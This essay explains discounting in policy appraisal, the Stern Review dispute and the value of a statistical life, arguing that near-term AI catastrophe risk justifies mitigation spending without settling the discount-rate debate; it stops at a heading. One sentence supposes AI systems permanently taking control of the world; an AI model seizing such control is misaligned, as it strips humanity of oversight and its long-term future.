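# Why near-term AI risk reduces reliance on contested discounting choices

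## Discounting, cost-benefit analysis and the argument in outline

Many public policies cost money now and bring their benefits years later. To compare the two, economists discount costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they fall. The size of this reduction has long been disputed, and it can decide whether a policy with distant benefits looks worthwhile. The best-known case is the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern produced for the British government. It called for large and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Critics, including Weitzman (2007) in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate.

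Some economists and philosophers think the case for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe can be made without settling this dispute. Such a catastrophe might kill people who are alive today, perhaps within a decade or two, and governments already spend money to protect living people from smaller dangers such as car crashes and air pollution. The main statement of the argument is *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter for a collection of essays on longtermism. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar view with an economic model. Both works use the ordinary tools of policy appraisal, on which the argument depends.

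### Present value and the two reasons to discount

Suppose a project will yield £100 in ten years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, we divide the £100 by 1.03 once for each year of waiting, ten times in all, and get £74.41. That is the project's present value. A government that uses this rate should accept the project if it costs £70 today and turn it down if it costs £80. In general, a benefit B that arrives in t years has the present value

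PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. Inflation plays no part in this. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for officials, has them strip out inflation before they discount anything.

A later pound can be worth less than a present one for two different reasons. The first is that someone might give later welfare less weight simply because it is later, so that a headache ten years from now counts for less than an equally painful one today. Economists call the yearly rate at which this weight falls the pure rate of time preference, and write it δ (delta). If δ is 1% a year, the headache in ten years counts about a tenth less.

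The other reason for discounting applies even to someone who cares about all moments equally. People usually grow richer over time, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people will be about 22% richer in ten years, and an extra £100 will do them less good than it would do us now.

The Ramsey equation, which economists trace to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, puts the two together:

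r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on money or consumption, δ is the pure rate of time preference, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, someone with twice your consumption benefits half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, they benefit a quarter as much.

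In Britain, for example, HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, which makes 2.5%, and then adds 1% for unpredictable disasters and other risks that appraisals usually leave out, for a total of 3.5%. The Treasury commissioned two economists to review that rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3%, with slower growth and a higher η. The Treasury announced a cut to 3% in September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters.

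Under the February guidance, officials discount effects on health and life at 1.5%. They leave out the ηg term because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise in the way that an extra pound does. Freeman and Groom would drop this separate rate. They would convert health into money year by year, let its money value rise with incomes, and discount the result at the same rate as other effects. If that value grows by 2% a year, the two methods give almost the same present values.

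Setting δ at zero does not set r at zero, because growth still gives a reason to discount. Mintz-Woo (2021) explains in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* that if future people will be richer than we are, an extra unit of consumption does more good now, even if their welfare matters exactly as much as ours. The resulting rate can be substantial. Weitzman notes that r is 6% when δ = 0, η = 3 and g = 2%. According to Rose, in *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, many readers took Stern to be recommending a discount rate of 0.1%, but that was only his δ, and his full rate was about 1.4%.

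The choice of η may matter more than the choice of δ. Mintz-Woo gives the usual range for δ as 0 to 1.5% a year and for η as 0.5 to 4. Moving δ across its range changes r by 1.5 percentage points, while moving η across its range changes r by 7 points if growth is 2%.

### Ethical principle or market behaviour

Economists can measure growth and try to forecast it. The other inputs are harder to determine, and there are two broad ways to do so.

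Stern argued on ethical grounds that if a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, δ should be close to zero, with at most a small allowance for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. William Nordhaus, an economist known for his climate models, treated climate policy as an investment that has to earn as much as the other investments a society could make with the same money. He therefore took r directly from market returns and, on Mintz-Woo's account, arrived at 4 to 6% a year.

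The case for following the market is partly democratic. People's saving and investing shows that they prefer benefits sooner, and an economist who overrides that preference seems to be substituting a private moral view. Weitzman calls Stern's choice paternalistic for this reason. The natural reply is that only people alive now save and invest, so market rates don't show what later generations would want. Mintz-Woo finds that both sides appeal to impartiality. Those who follow the market try to be impartial between people's preferences, while those who follow Stern try to be impartial between welfare at different times.

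The two methods can give similar rates. In June 2026 Freeman and Groom used the Ramsey equation to calculate a British rate of 1.875%. This includes a deduction of half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters, but no premium for project risk. Inflation-protected government bonds were then yielding about 2%. The value of δ was still disputed. Freeman and Groom treat both 0 and 0.5% as plausible and keep 0.5%, partly because of expert opinion, while the research centre CETEx recommended zero in its submission to the review.

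### Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis approves a policy if its benefits, valued in money and discounted, exceed its costs. The money value of a benefit is what the people who receive it would be willing to pay for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that when a policy passes this test, the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers. The test does not require them to do so, so some people may end up worse off, and it takes no account of who wins and who loses.

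Valuing policies that save lives takes a further step, because survival has no market price. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, one of them would die if the risk remained. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

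The evidence for such numbers comes mostly from what people do. The economist W. Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019) that American workers earn about $1,000 more a year for accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, so employers pay about $10 million for each expected death. Researchers also look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or ask them in surveys. Official figures can be somewhat higher, such as the $14.2 million for 2025 in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

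A VSL of $10 million is a price for small changes in risk, added up over many people. It does not mean that a particular person's life is worth $10 million, or that anyone would accept certain death for that price. The EPA has considered dropping the term because it is easily misunderstood, and notes that its own rules typically lower a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole country. A policy that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would save 33,000 lives in expectation, given a population of 330 million. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $330 billion. If the deaths would have come ten years from now, a 3% discount rate reduces the benefit to about $246 billion. The policy passes the cost-benefit test if it costs less than that today.

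### Longtermism, zero time preference and the present-people calculation

Concern for the future can mean several things, and debates about catastrophic risk often run them together.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist, should weigh heavily in present decisions. Shulman and Thornley focus mainly on what they call a strong longtermist policy, which starts from the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject this idea, and some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist.

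Zero time preference is the much narrower claim that δ = 0, meaning that a given amount of welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. It doesn't settle whose welfare to include in the sum. For example, a thirty-year-old woman who thinks her life at seventy matters as much as her life now has zero time preference about her own welfare, but she need not have any view on whether human extinction after her death would be bad.

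A present-people calculation counts only benefits to people alive today. The underlying view is what philosophers call person-affecting: an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and nothing can be worse for people who never exist. An analyst who doesn't hold this view can still use the calculation to see how strong the case for a policy remains without counting benefits to future people.

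These commitments are mostly independent of one another. Jones's baseline calculation gives future generations no weight and uses a δ of about 1% a year. Nordhaus's 1994 climate model used a δ of 3% but still counted losses to people born long afterwards. The thirty-year-old could count only present people and set δ to zero. The exception is that longtermism requires a low δ. At a constant δ of even 1% a year, welfare a thousand years away has about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of welfare today, so most of the far future has almost no effect on the total. A low δ is not enough for longtermism, which also requires a view about the value of future people's existence.

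### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. If an AI catastrophe happens, it may well happen within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. The probability of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Mitigation, meaning spending or rules that lower this probability, can reduce it by a worthwhile amount at an acceptable cost.
4. Governments should value a reduction in this risk of death as they value reductions in other risks of death, with a standard VSL.
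5. Therefore mitigation passes a cost-benefit test, without a low δ and without any weight on future people.

"Not negligible" and "acceptable" are vague, but the test behind them is exact. Mitigation passes if

Δp × N × VSL / (1 + r)^t > C

where Δp is the amount by which mitigation lowers each person's probability of death, N is the number of people now alive whom the government counts, t is the number of years until the deaths would otherwise occur, and C is the cost, paid today. The calculation for the imaginary American policy above was an instance of this formula.

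The timing premise keeps t small. Shulman and Thornley look at catastrophes over the next ten years, and in Jones's baseline the risk occurs once, ten years from now. Timing also affects N, since a danger two centuries away would threaten nobody alive today.

Mitigation cannot remove more risk than there is, so the probability of catastrophe sets an upper limit on Δp even though it does not appear in the formula. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on published estimates of this probability, but note that these need not be accurate as long as the true risk exceeds some fairly low value.

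How close Δp comes to that ceiling depends on how effective mitigation is. Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government fund research on making powerful AI systems behave as their developers intend, research on how those systems work internally, and work on norms and institutions for developing them. Their cost-benefit calculation covers a package that also includes measures against nuclear war and pandemics, so its result does not apply to AI spending alone.

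The premise about valuation converts lives into money and counts only deaths. Shulman and Thornley therefore base their calculations on a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. If AI systems permanently took control of the world without killing anyone, that could be an existential catastrophe, but it would add nothing to the left side of the formula.

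None of this requires believing that future people do not matter. Jones writes that placing value on their welfare would raise the amount worth spending, and Shulman and Thornley claim that governments should do much more "even if future generations do not matter at all". Similarly, if the premises hold, someone who shares Stern's view of δ and someone who prefers Nordhaus's market rates can both accept the conclusion without first settling their disagreement.

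## How the discount rate decided the Stern Review's result

Stern's discount rate of 1.4% a year comes from the Ramsey equation with δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%. According to Ackerman (2007), the British Treasury's guidance at the time used a δ of 1.5% and a rate of 3.5%. Ackerman mostly sides with Stern in this report, *Debating Climate Economics*, which he wrote for the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

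Stern accepted only the chance of extinction as a reason to discount welfare, so his δ is a hazard rate, the probability per year that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year compounds to about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, so welfare a hundred years away counts for about 90% as much as welfare today. The figure has little evidence behind it. Ackerman calls it arbitrary, and Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, found it "only vaguely justified". The Review's result depended on the rate being close to zero.

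### A loss "now and forever"

The Stern Review's headline estimate was that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more. Ackerman explains how the range arose. The 5% covers only effects that have market prices. Adding rough values for health and the natural environment raises it to 11%, and assuming that the climate reacts more strongly to greenhouse gases raises it to about 14%. Stern reached 20% by giving extra weight to losses in poor countries. By comparison, he estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of output a year.

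The word "now" is easy to misread, because Stern seems to have estimated that no output was lost in 2006, as Nordhaus points out. In the high-damage case that Nordhaus examines, average losses are less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. Yet the annualised loss for that case is 14.4%, which is more than the loss in any of those years.

To calculate the annualised loss, the Stern Review first added up welfare along the consumption path lowered by climate damage, discounting it at δ. It then compared this total with the total for a world that has no climate damage and grows steadily but starts out poorer. The annualised loss is how much poorer that world must be at the start for the two totals to be equal.

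When η is 1, this is roughly a weighted average of the percentage losses in all future years, with weights that shrink by δ a year. At δ = 0.1%, about 82% of the total weight falls on the years after 2200, compared with only about 5% at δ = 1.5%. Nordhaus puts the average loss over the first two centuries at around 5%. If losses then stayed at 13.8% permanently, the weighted average at δ = 0.1% would be about 12%, so the low δ accounts for most of the jump to 14.4%.

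Ackerman thinks Nordhaus overlooked the source of the remainder, which is the Review's treatment of uncertainty. The Stern Review ran its climate model 1,000 times with different values for 31 uncertain quantities, so the annualised figure also reflects the risk of outcomes much worse than the average.

### The wrinkle

Nordhaus devised a thought experiment to show what such weights imply. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will permanently reduce world output by 0.01%, starting in 2200. Nordhaus calculates that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle, a result he calls absurd.

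A simplified calculation shows why Nordhaus's figure is so large. With η = 1, growth cancels out, because a richer world loses more dollars when it loses 0.01% of its output, but each dollar matters proportionately less. Only δ then discounts future losses. At δ = 0.1%, a permanent loss of 0.01% a year is worth 0.01% / 0.1%, or 10% of one year's consumption, and delaying the loss by two centuries lowers that only to about 8%. This calculation ignores population growth and gives about half of Nordhaus's figure, but even 8% is a lot to pay. At δ = 1.5%, the delayed loss is worth less than 0.04% of one year's consumption.

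Someone who shares Stern's ethics might accept the bill, because the payment is made once and the harm, though slight, lasts a thousand years on average if humanity's chance of dying out is 0.1% a year. The example is more awkward because the people who pay are much poorer than the people who benefit. On Stern's growth forecast, consumption per person rises from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, and would still reach $81,000 if climate damage took 13.8% of it. In the wrinkle example, people today would therefore give up a noticeable part of a year's consumption to prevent a loss that people about twelve times richer would hardly notice.

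Nordhaus also worried about uncertain events. If the wrinkle had only a 10% chance of being real, Stern's values would still justify paying almost 2% of current income to remove it, and almost as much if it started in 2400 instead of 2200. Conventional rates would justify paying 0.0002% if it started in 2200. With δ near zero, a small revision to a speculative forecast of the distant future could justify a large change in spending today. Nordhaus imagined governments starting wars now because of nuclear proliferation that might happen a century later.

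### The return on other investments

Nordhaus wanted climate policy to match market returns. A winter 2025–26 article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, illustrates the reasoning with a policy that costs $10 trillion today and prevents $100 trillion of damage in a hundred years. If the same $10 trillion could earn 3% a year elsewhere, it would grow to more than $190 trillion, and our descendants could bear the damage and still be better off. At 2% it would grow to only about $70 trillion, so preventing the damage would be the better investment. In the 2007 version of his critique, Nordhaus preferred a rate of 5.5%, which follows from his δ of 1.5% if η is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year.

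Nordhaus tested how much the rate mattered with DICE, his own model of the climate and the economy. With his usual settings, including a δ that starts at 3%, the best carbon tax for 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon. When he changed only δ, to 0.1%, the tax rose to $159. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η from 1 to 2.25, so that saving and interest rates in the model again matched those in the real economy. The tax fell to about $20.

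So someone can share Stern's view of δ and still favour Nordhaus's gradual policy. The strong result needed both parameters to be low.

The investment argument has a weakness over very long periods. Nobody sells a safe asset that pays out in a hundred years, and nothing obliges the generations in between to leave the fund alone. People harmed by the damage in the future might therefore never receive the compensation that makes investing look better.

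It is also unclear which market return to use. Weitzman gives about 1% a year for short-term American government debt and about 7% for shares. Explaining both returns with a single δ and η is a well-known puzzle in economics. When Weitzman solved for the values that would fit the data in a standard model, he got a δ of 151% a year and an η of 150, which nobody would use to set climate policy. He still thought Stern's values were too far from how people behave, but economists evidently can't read δ and η directly off market data.

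### How much should we save?

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta criticized the review on different grounds. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), he accepted Stern's δ of 0.1% but rejected his η of 1.

An η of 1 means that a 1% loss counts the same whoever suffers it. The Cato Institute article adapts an example from Dasgupta in which one person lives on $360 a year and another on $36,000. With η = 1, taking $3.60 from the first is as bad as taking $360 from the second. Dasgupta thought this showed too little concern for inequality and led Stern to ask too much of the present generation on behalf of richer future generations.

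To show how much, he considered a simple economy in which investment always earns 4% a year. The share of income that people ought to save in such an economy is

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

which with Stern's values is (4 − 0.1) / 4, or 97.5%. Britain was saving about 15% of its output. If η is 2, the formula gives about 49%, and if η is 3 it gives 32.5%.

The 97.5% saving rate became one of the best-known objections to Stern, but it depends heavily on a simple economy in which the return stays at 4% however much people invest and saving is the only way to get richer. Ackerman reports the economist Brad DeLong's reply that Stern's values imply quite believable saving rates once technology also improves. Smith (2010) thought the debate needed a rigorous account of saving in the models that economists actually use for climate policy, so she studied the question in detail in *Stern, climate policy and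 saving rates*. In the standard growth model, where each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, saving at Stern's values settles below 30% of output.

The objection still partly holds in a model with technical progress. When Nordhaus put Stern's δ into DICE, which includes such progress, the world's net saving rate almost doubled, and consumption had to fall by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. That is a large sacrifice to ask of people who are poorer than those it would benefit, though far smaller than having to live on 2.5% of one's income.

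A higher η can weaken or strengthen the case for climate action. If consumption keeps growing, a higher η raises the discount rate. If climate change might leave future people poorer than we are, it gives their losses more weight. With δ = 0.1%, η = 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r is −1.9%, so damage counts for more the later it falls. Dasgupta did not claim that the first effect must be stronger, but he criticised Stern for not testing which one was.

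### One per cent now for five per cent in a century

Weitzman reduced the dispute to whether the world should give up 1% of its output today to avoid losing 5% of its output a hundred years from now.

He compared Stern's values with what he called a "trio of twos": δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which make r = 6%. This was his own rough guess at what most economists would find reasonable, and he offered no poll to support it. At Stern's 1.4%, £100 of damage a century away has a present value of about £25. At 6% it is worth about 25p, a hundredth as much. (Weitzman compounds continuously, which gives slightly different figures from yearly compounding.)

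For the trade itself, the size of the future economy matters as well. Output grows at g, so 5% of it in a hundred years is a much larger sum than 5% today, and discounting then shrinks that sum at r. The benefit-cost ratio is

B/C = 5 × e^(−100(r − g))

and the Ramsey equation gives r − g = δ + (η − 1)g. If η is 1, the last term disappears and r − g equals δ, whatever the growth rate. On Stern's values the ratio is 5 × e^(−0.1), or 4.5, and the world should plainly accept the trade. On the trio of twos it is 5 × e^(−4), or about 0.09, and the world should refuse it.

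The trade breaks even when r exceeds g by about 1.6 percentage points. We can use the same formula to see how the result changes as we alter Stern's values step by step.

| Values | δ | η | g | r | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5 |
| Stern with a higher η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Stern with a higher δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.1 |
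| Stern with both higher | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 0.3 |
| Weitzman's trio of twos | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.09 |

With either change alone, the trade is still barely worth making, but with both it is not. The gap between 4.5 and 0.09 is so wide because the difference in discount rates compounds over a hundred years. Over a decade, the gap would be far smaller.

Weitzman argued that if we think 1.4% and 6% are equally likely to be the correct rate, we should average the present values they give, not the rates themselves. The average of £25 and 25p is about £12.50, which is equivalent to discounting at about 2% over a century, much closer to Stern's rate than to 6%. The investment argument also supports a rate below 6%. If climate damage depends only partly on how well the rest of the economy does, the right rate lies between the return on safe debt and the return on shares, and over a century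 it is close to the return on safe debt. Weitzman ended up with a rate of roughly 2 to 4%, not 6%, which supports less urgent action than Stern wanted but more than his critics did.

### Stern's defence

Stern defended his choice of δ. He replied that a rate of 1.5% a year would mean telling your grandchildren that their lives matter less than half as much as yours because they come fifty years later. According to a review of his later book *The Global Deal* (2009), economists had observed time preferences of 2 to 4% a year among decision-makers, but Stern thought such behaviour irrelevant to a problem that affects many generations over several centuries.

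He was more willing to discuss η, but noted that Dasgupta's preferred values, between 2 and 4, would also demand very radical redistribution from rich to poor today. Few people who cite a high η as a reason to go slowly on climate change also call for that redistribution. His reply shows that their position is inconsistent, but not that 1 is the right value, since someone could accept both slower climate action and radical redistribution.

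His team also published the sensitivity tests that Dasgupta had asked for. In Stern's base case the annualised loss was 10.9% of consumption. It fell to 3.3% with δ at 1.5%, and to 3.4% with η at 2. Both figures still exceed the 1% cost of cutting emissions, so the team considered the policy still justified. Weitzman thought the tests counted against Stern's conclusion, because they showed how much of the estimated damage disappeared at higher interest rates. The table above suggests why both sides could cite the tests, since Stern's conclusion can hold with a conventional value for either δ or η, but in Weitzman's trade it fails when both are conventional.

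The economist Kenneth Arrow gave Stern stronger support. He used the Review's estimates of costs and benefits for the case in which the climate reacts strongly to greenhouse gases, and set η at 2. He found that the policy's benefits would exceed its costs for any δ below 8.5%, which is far above any value that had been proposed. His result is hard to compare with Weitzman's, because Weitzman's trade puts all the benefit a century away, and a high rate reduces earlier benefits much less. But Arrow's result is a serious counterexample to the claim that only an extreme discount rate could justify Stern's policy.

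In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) complained of "serious analytical errors" in many discussions of discounting. He blamed them partly on economists who had paid too little attention to how large the damage might be, and partly on problems with the information that markets provide. The first point applies to the Ramsey equation, because an analyst who fixes g at 2% before considering climate change has assumed that the damage will have little effect on growth.

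### Whether economists and philosophers have since agreed

Economists still have not agreed on a discount rate. *Discounting and Climate Policy* (van der Ploeg 2020), a survey of the research, places Nordhaus and his market-based rate at one end of the debate, and Stern and the philosopher John Broome at the other. The Cato Institute article, written nearly twenty years after the Review, also finds no consensus, and quotes a 2014 survey by the economists Christian Gollier and James Hammitt that found none either.

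The philosopher John Rawls and the economists Arthur Pigou and Robert Solow all argued that δ should be zero. Arrow supported Stern's policy but favoured a positive rate. He was persuaded by work suggesting that a zero δ could require people to put off all consumption for the sake of later generations if investment is productive and the future is endless. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn questioned the ethical premise behind a zero δ. They observed that parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and that it need not be wrong to care somewhat less about very distant descendants.

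Published estimates of η generally centre on about 2, according to a comment by the economist Michael Greenstone that the article cites. That is some evidence against Stern's choice of 1, although the estimates range from 1 to 4.

These choices still matter a great deal. The article varied only δ and η in a recent climate model, using values from the literature and leaving the model's science and economic forecasts unchanged. The estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide ranged from $39 to $279. Van der Ploeg's simpler calculation shows each parameter's effect. With δ = 0, η = 2 and g = 2%, he gets $18.50 a ton. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers this to $10.60, while lowering η to 1.5 doubles it to $37.

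### How much of the result was discounting

Nordhaus wrote that the Review's conclusions depended "decisively" on a near-zero δ. His own figures mostly support this. Stern's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon was $311, about eighteen times the $17 from DICE. Changing δ alone accounts for a factor of nine, and other features of Stern's analysis account for the remaining factor of two. In 1992 the economist William Cline used a discount rate of 1.5% and reached conclusions much like Stern's, and Nordhaus objected then for much the same reason.

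Critics also objected to parts of the Review other than discounting. Richard Tol and Gary Yohe accused Stern of choosing the most pessimistic studies of damage, Robert Mendelsohn thought he had underrated people's ability to adapt, and several critics found his estimate of the cost of cutting emissions too low. Some of the assumptions about damage matter as much as δ. When Stern's team replaced their range of uncertain values with single best guesses, the loss fell from 10.9% to 3.3%, the same drop as when they raised δ to 1.5%. When they made damage grow with the cube of the temperature rise, the loss rose to 34.2%. So discounting was the main target and probably the largest single influence, but a different discount rate would not have settled the other disputes.

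Weitzman thought the argument about discount rates distracted from a more important reason to act, which was to insure against catastrophe. He read the climate science of 2007 as implying roughly a 3% chance that the world would warm by more than 6°C within a century. Ordinary saving could pay for sea walls and air conditioning, but it could not replace a wrecked biosphere. We also have too little experience to say how likely the worst outcomes are. Because we can't rule out futures in which people are desperately poor, the expected value in his model of guaranteeing future people one more unit of consumption has no upper limit. He believed that this could in principle outweigh the discounting of distant events. Even so, he recommended less immediate action than Stern did. He wanted governments to tighten emissions limits steadily, fund research into early warning signs of disaster, and decide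 in ten or twenty years whether to do more.

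## What a short horizon does to the discount rate

We can run Weitzman's trade again with a nearer danger. The world still gives up 1% of its output today to avoid losing 5% later, but the loss now comes after t years instead of a hundred. The benefit-cost ratio becomes

B/C = 5 × e^(−((η − 1)g + δ)t)

Because t multiplies everything else in the exponent, a shorter wait reduces the effect of δ, η and g together.

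| Years until the loss | Ratio on Stern's values | Ratio on the trio of twos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.95 | 3.35 |
| 20 | 4.90 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 4.80 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 4.52 | 0.09 |

The first ratio is about fifty times the second at a hundred years, but only about one and a half times the second at ten years. At ten years, both sides should accept the trade. With all three values set to two, the trade breaks even at just over 40 years.

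If growth is 2%, a δ of 1% with an η of 2.5 gives the same ratios as the trio, and so does a δ of zero with an η of 3. Weitzman thought these values reasonable too.

The figure of 40 years depends on how large the benefit is relative to the cost. If giving up 1% of output prevented a loss of only 1.5%, the trio of twos would break even at about ten years. A short horizon makes policies with large benefits easier to justify, but a policy whose benefits barely exceed its costs can still fail.

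### When the same people pay and benefit

Much of the dispute over δ arises because the people who pay for a policy are almost entirely different from those who benefit from it a century later. Over ten or twenty years, they are mostly the same people. Shulman and Thornley estimate that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved.

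Stern objected that people using a δ of 1.5% would value their grandchildren's lives at less than half their own. A forty-year-old woman who applies the same rate to herself gives her welfare at fifty about 86% of the weight she gives her welfare now. We might think she is impatient, but she isn't being unfair to anyone else.

The case for using market rates is also stronger over a short period. As the Cato Institute article notes, interest rates reflect how people spread consumption over their own lives, not how they weigh their interests against those of later generations. They are therefore poor evidence for how to discount a danger two centuries away, but much better evidence for one a decade away. A short horizon also avoids the problem that safe long-term assets are scarce. In June 2026, by Freeman and Groom's figures, investors could buy British government bonds that paid 1.7% a year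 above inflation for ten years, or 2.2% for twenty.

Some unfairness can remain among people alive today. Market rates mostly reflect the choices of people rich enough to save, and an eighty-year-old taxpayer who helps pay for mitigation has fewer years to benefit from it than a twenty-year-old.

British officials treat fairness between generations as a concern for long horizons. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury asked them to repeat an appraisal with δ set to zero only if the appraisal covered more than 50 years, and cited the Stern Review as the reason. Under the Treasury's discount factors, setting δ to zero raises the present value of a benefit 60 years away by 31%, but raises it by only 5% for a benefit 10 years away.

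### Fast growth and losses of money

So far growth has been 1.3% or 2% a year, but AI might raise it far above that, and a short horizon would then do much less to limit the effect of the dispute over discounting. Suppose consumption per person grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. After twenty years people are more than seven times as rich. If η is 2, an extra pound does them less than a fiftieth of the good it would do now, so there is little reason to make sacrifices today to protect their money.

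The table gives the ratios for the same trade, with a loss ten or twenty years away.

| Values | 2% growth, 10 years | 2% growth, 20 years | 10% growth, 10 years | 10% growth, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 (Stern) | 4.95 | 4.90 | 4.95 | 4.90 |
| δ = 2%, η = 2 | 3.35 | 2.25 | 1.51 | 0.45 |
| δ = 1%, η = 2.5 | 3.35 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| δ = 0, η = 3 | 3.35 | 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

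With 10% growth, a δ of 2% and an η of 2, r is 22%, and the trade stops being worthwhile after about 13 years. With Stern's values the result doesn't change, because growth cancels out when η is 1. The old disagreement therefore reappears even at horizons under two decades, though it is now mostly about η. The last row shows this best, because someone who weights later and present welfare equally would refuse the trade even at ten years.

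Uncertainty about growth weakens this result. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, we should average the ratios, for the same reason that Weitzman averaged present values. With δ at 2% and η at 2, the average ratio for a loss twenty years away is 1.35, so the trade is still worth making.

The trade also assumes that the loss is small compared with the economy. A disaster that made people much poorer would raise the value of each pound they had left, which is why Weitzman thought of climate policy as insurance. But fast growth weakens that argument too. After twenty years of 10% growth, people who lost half their consumption would still be more than three times as rich as we are.

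Freeman and Groom think a standard discount rate may be unsuitable for the largest projects, partly because such projects could change the economy's growth rate. They recommend estimating the effects on welfare directly. This approach seems right for AI policy, but it still requires choosing η, because the analyst has to decide how much an extra pound is worth to a rich person.

### Why lives are different

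Growth affects the value of lives differently. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is defined by how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and richer people will pay more for the same reduction.

Let V be the welfare that a person would lose by dying, and u'(c) the welfare that one more pound brings to someone whose consumption is c. Paying m pounds costs that person m × u'(c) in welfare. If the payment lowers their risk of death by a small amount Δp, they gain Δp × V. The most they would pay is the sum that makes the two equal, so m = Δp × V / u'(c). Dividing by Δp gives the price per expected life:

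VSL = V / u'(c)

When consumption grows at g, u'(c) falls by ηg a year, which is what η measures. If V stays the same, the VSL must therefore rise by ηg a year. To find the present value of saving a life in t years, we let the VSL grow and then discount it at r = δ + ηg:

VSL today × e^(ηgt) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t) = VSL today × e^(−δt)

The two growth terms cancel, which leaves only δ.

If the VSL is $10 million today, δ is 2% and η is 2, preventing a death ten years from now has a present value of $8.2 million whether growth is 2% or 10%. At 2% growth, the VSL rises to $14.9 million in ten years and is discounted at 6%. At 10% growth, it rises to $73.9 million and is discounted at 22%. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, the present value is $9.9 million. The results from Stern's values and the trio of twos therefore differ by only about a fifth, whatever the growth rate.

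The analyst doesn't need to forecast growth, because two effects cancel. If people turn out to be rich, a pound is worth less but a life is worth more pounds, and the reverse is true if they turn out to be poor.

The result depends on V staying constant. If richer people have better lives, they lose more by dying, and V rises with income. Later deaths would then count for more than the formula implies. Aging lowers V, because a person ten years older usually has fewer years left.

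The analyst must also raise the VSL fast enough. If η is 2 but an agency raises the VSL only in proportion to income, the VSL rises at g instead of 2g and offsets only half of the growth term in the discount rate. With 10% growth and a δ of 2%, a life saved in ten years would then be worth $3 million today instead of $8.2 million. How fast willingness to pay rises with income is an empirical question, and Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to measure it for health. Until then, they would accept a rise of about 2% a year, which is close to the 1.9% implied by their own η of 1.25 and g of 1.5%.

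If an agency holds the VSL fixed, there is no cancellation, and it discounts lives as if they were money. Shulman and Thornley do this in their main calculation. They apply a current VSL of $7 million to deaths ten years away and discount at 7%, which cuts the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion. If the VSL rose with income and δ were 2%, the benefit would be about $1.04 trillion. For deaths twenty years away, the gap would be wider, with a benefit of $328 billion under their method and about $850 billion under the alternative. Their method therefore understates the value of mitigation, which makes their argument for it conservative.

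The mistake would be much worse if an agency raised its discount rate to match fast growth but left the VSL alone, because it would then value future lives less as people became richer. At a 22% discount rate and a VSL of $10 million, saving a life in ten years would have a present value of $1.1 million, and saving one in twenty years about $120,000.

The choice of δ remains, and evidence from financial markets is less useful for health than for money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, published in November 2026, the consultant Hayden Holmes notes that nobody can save or trade health as they can money. He adds that many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health later in life. Their δ for health, if they have one, might be very low or even negative.

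### Official rates in 2026

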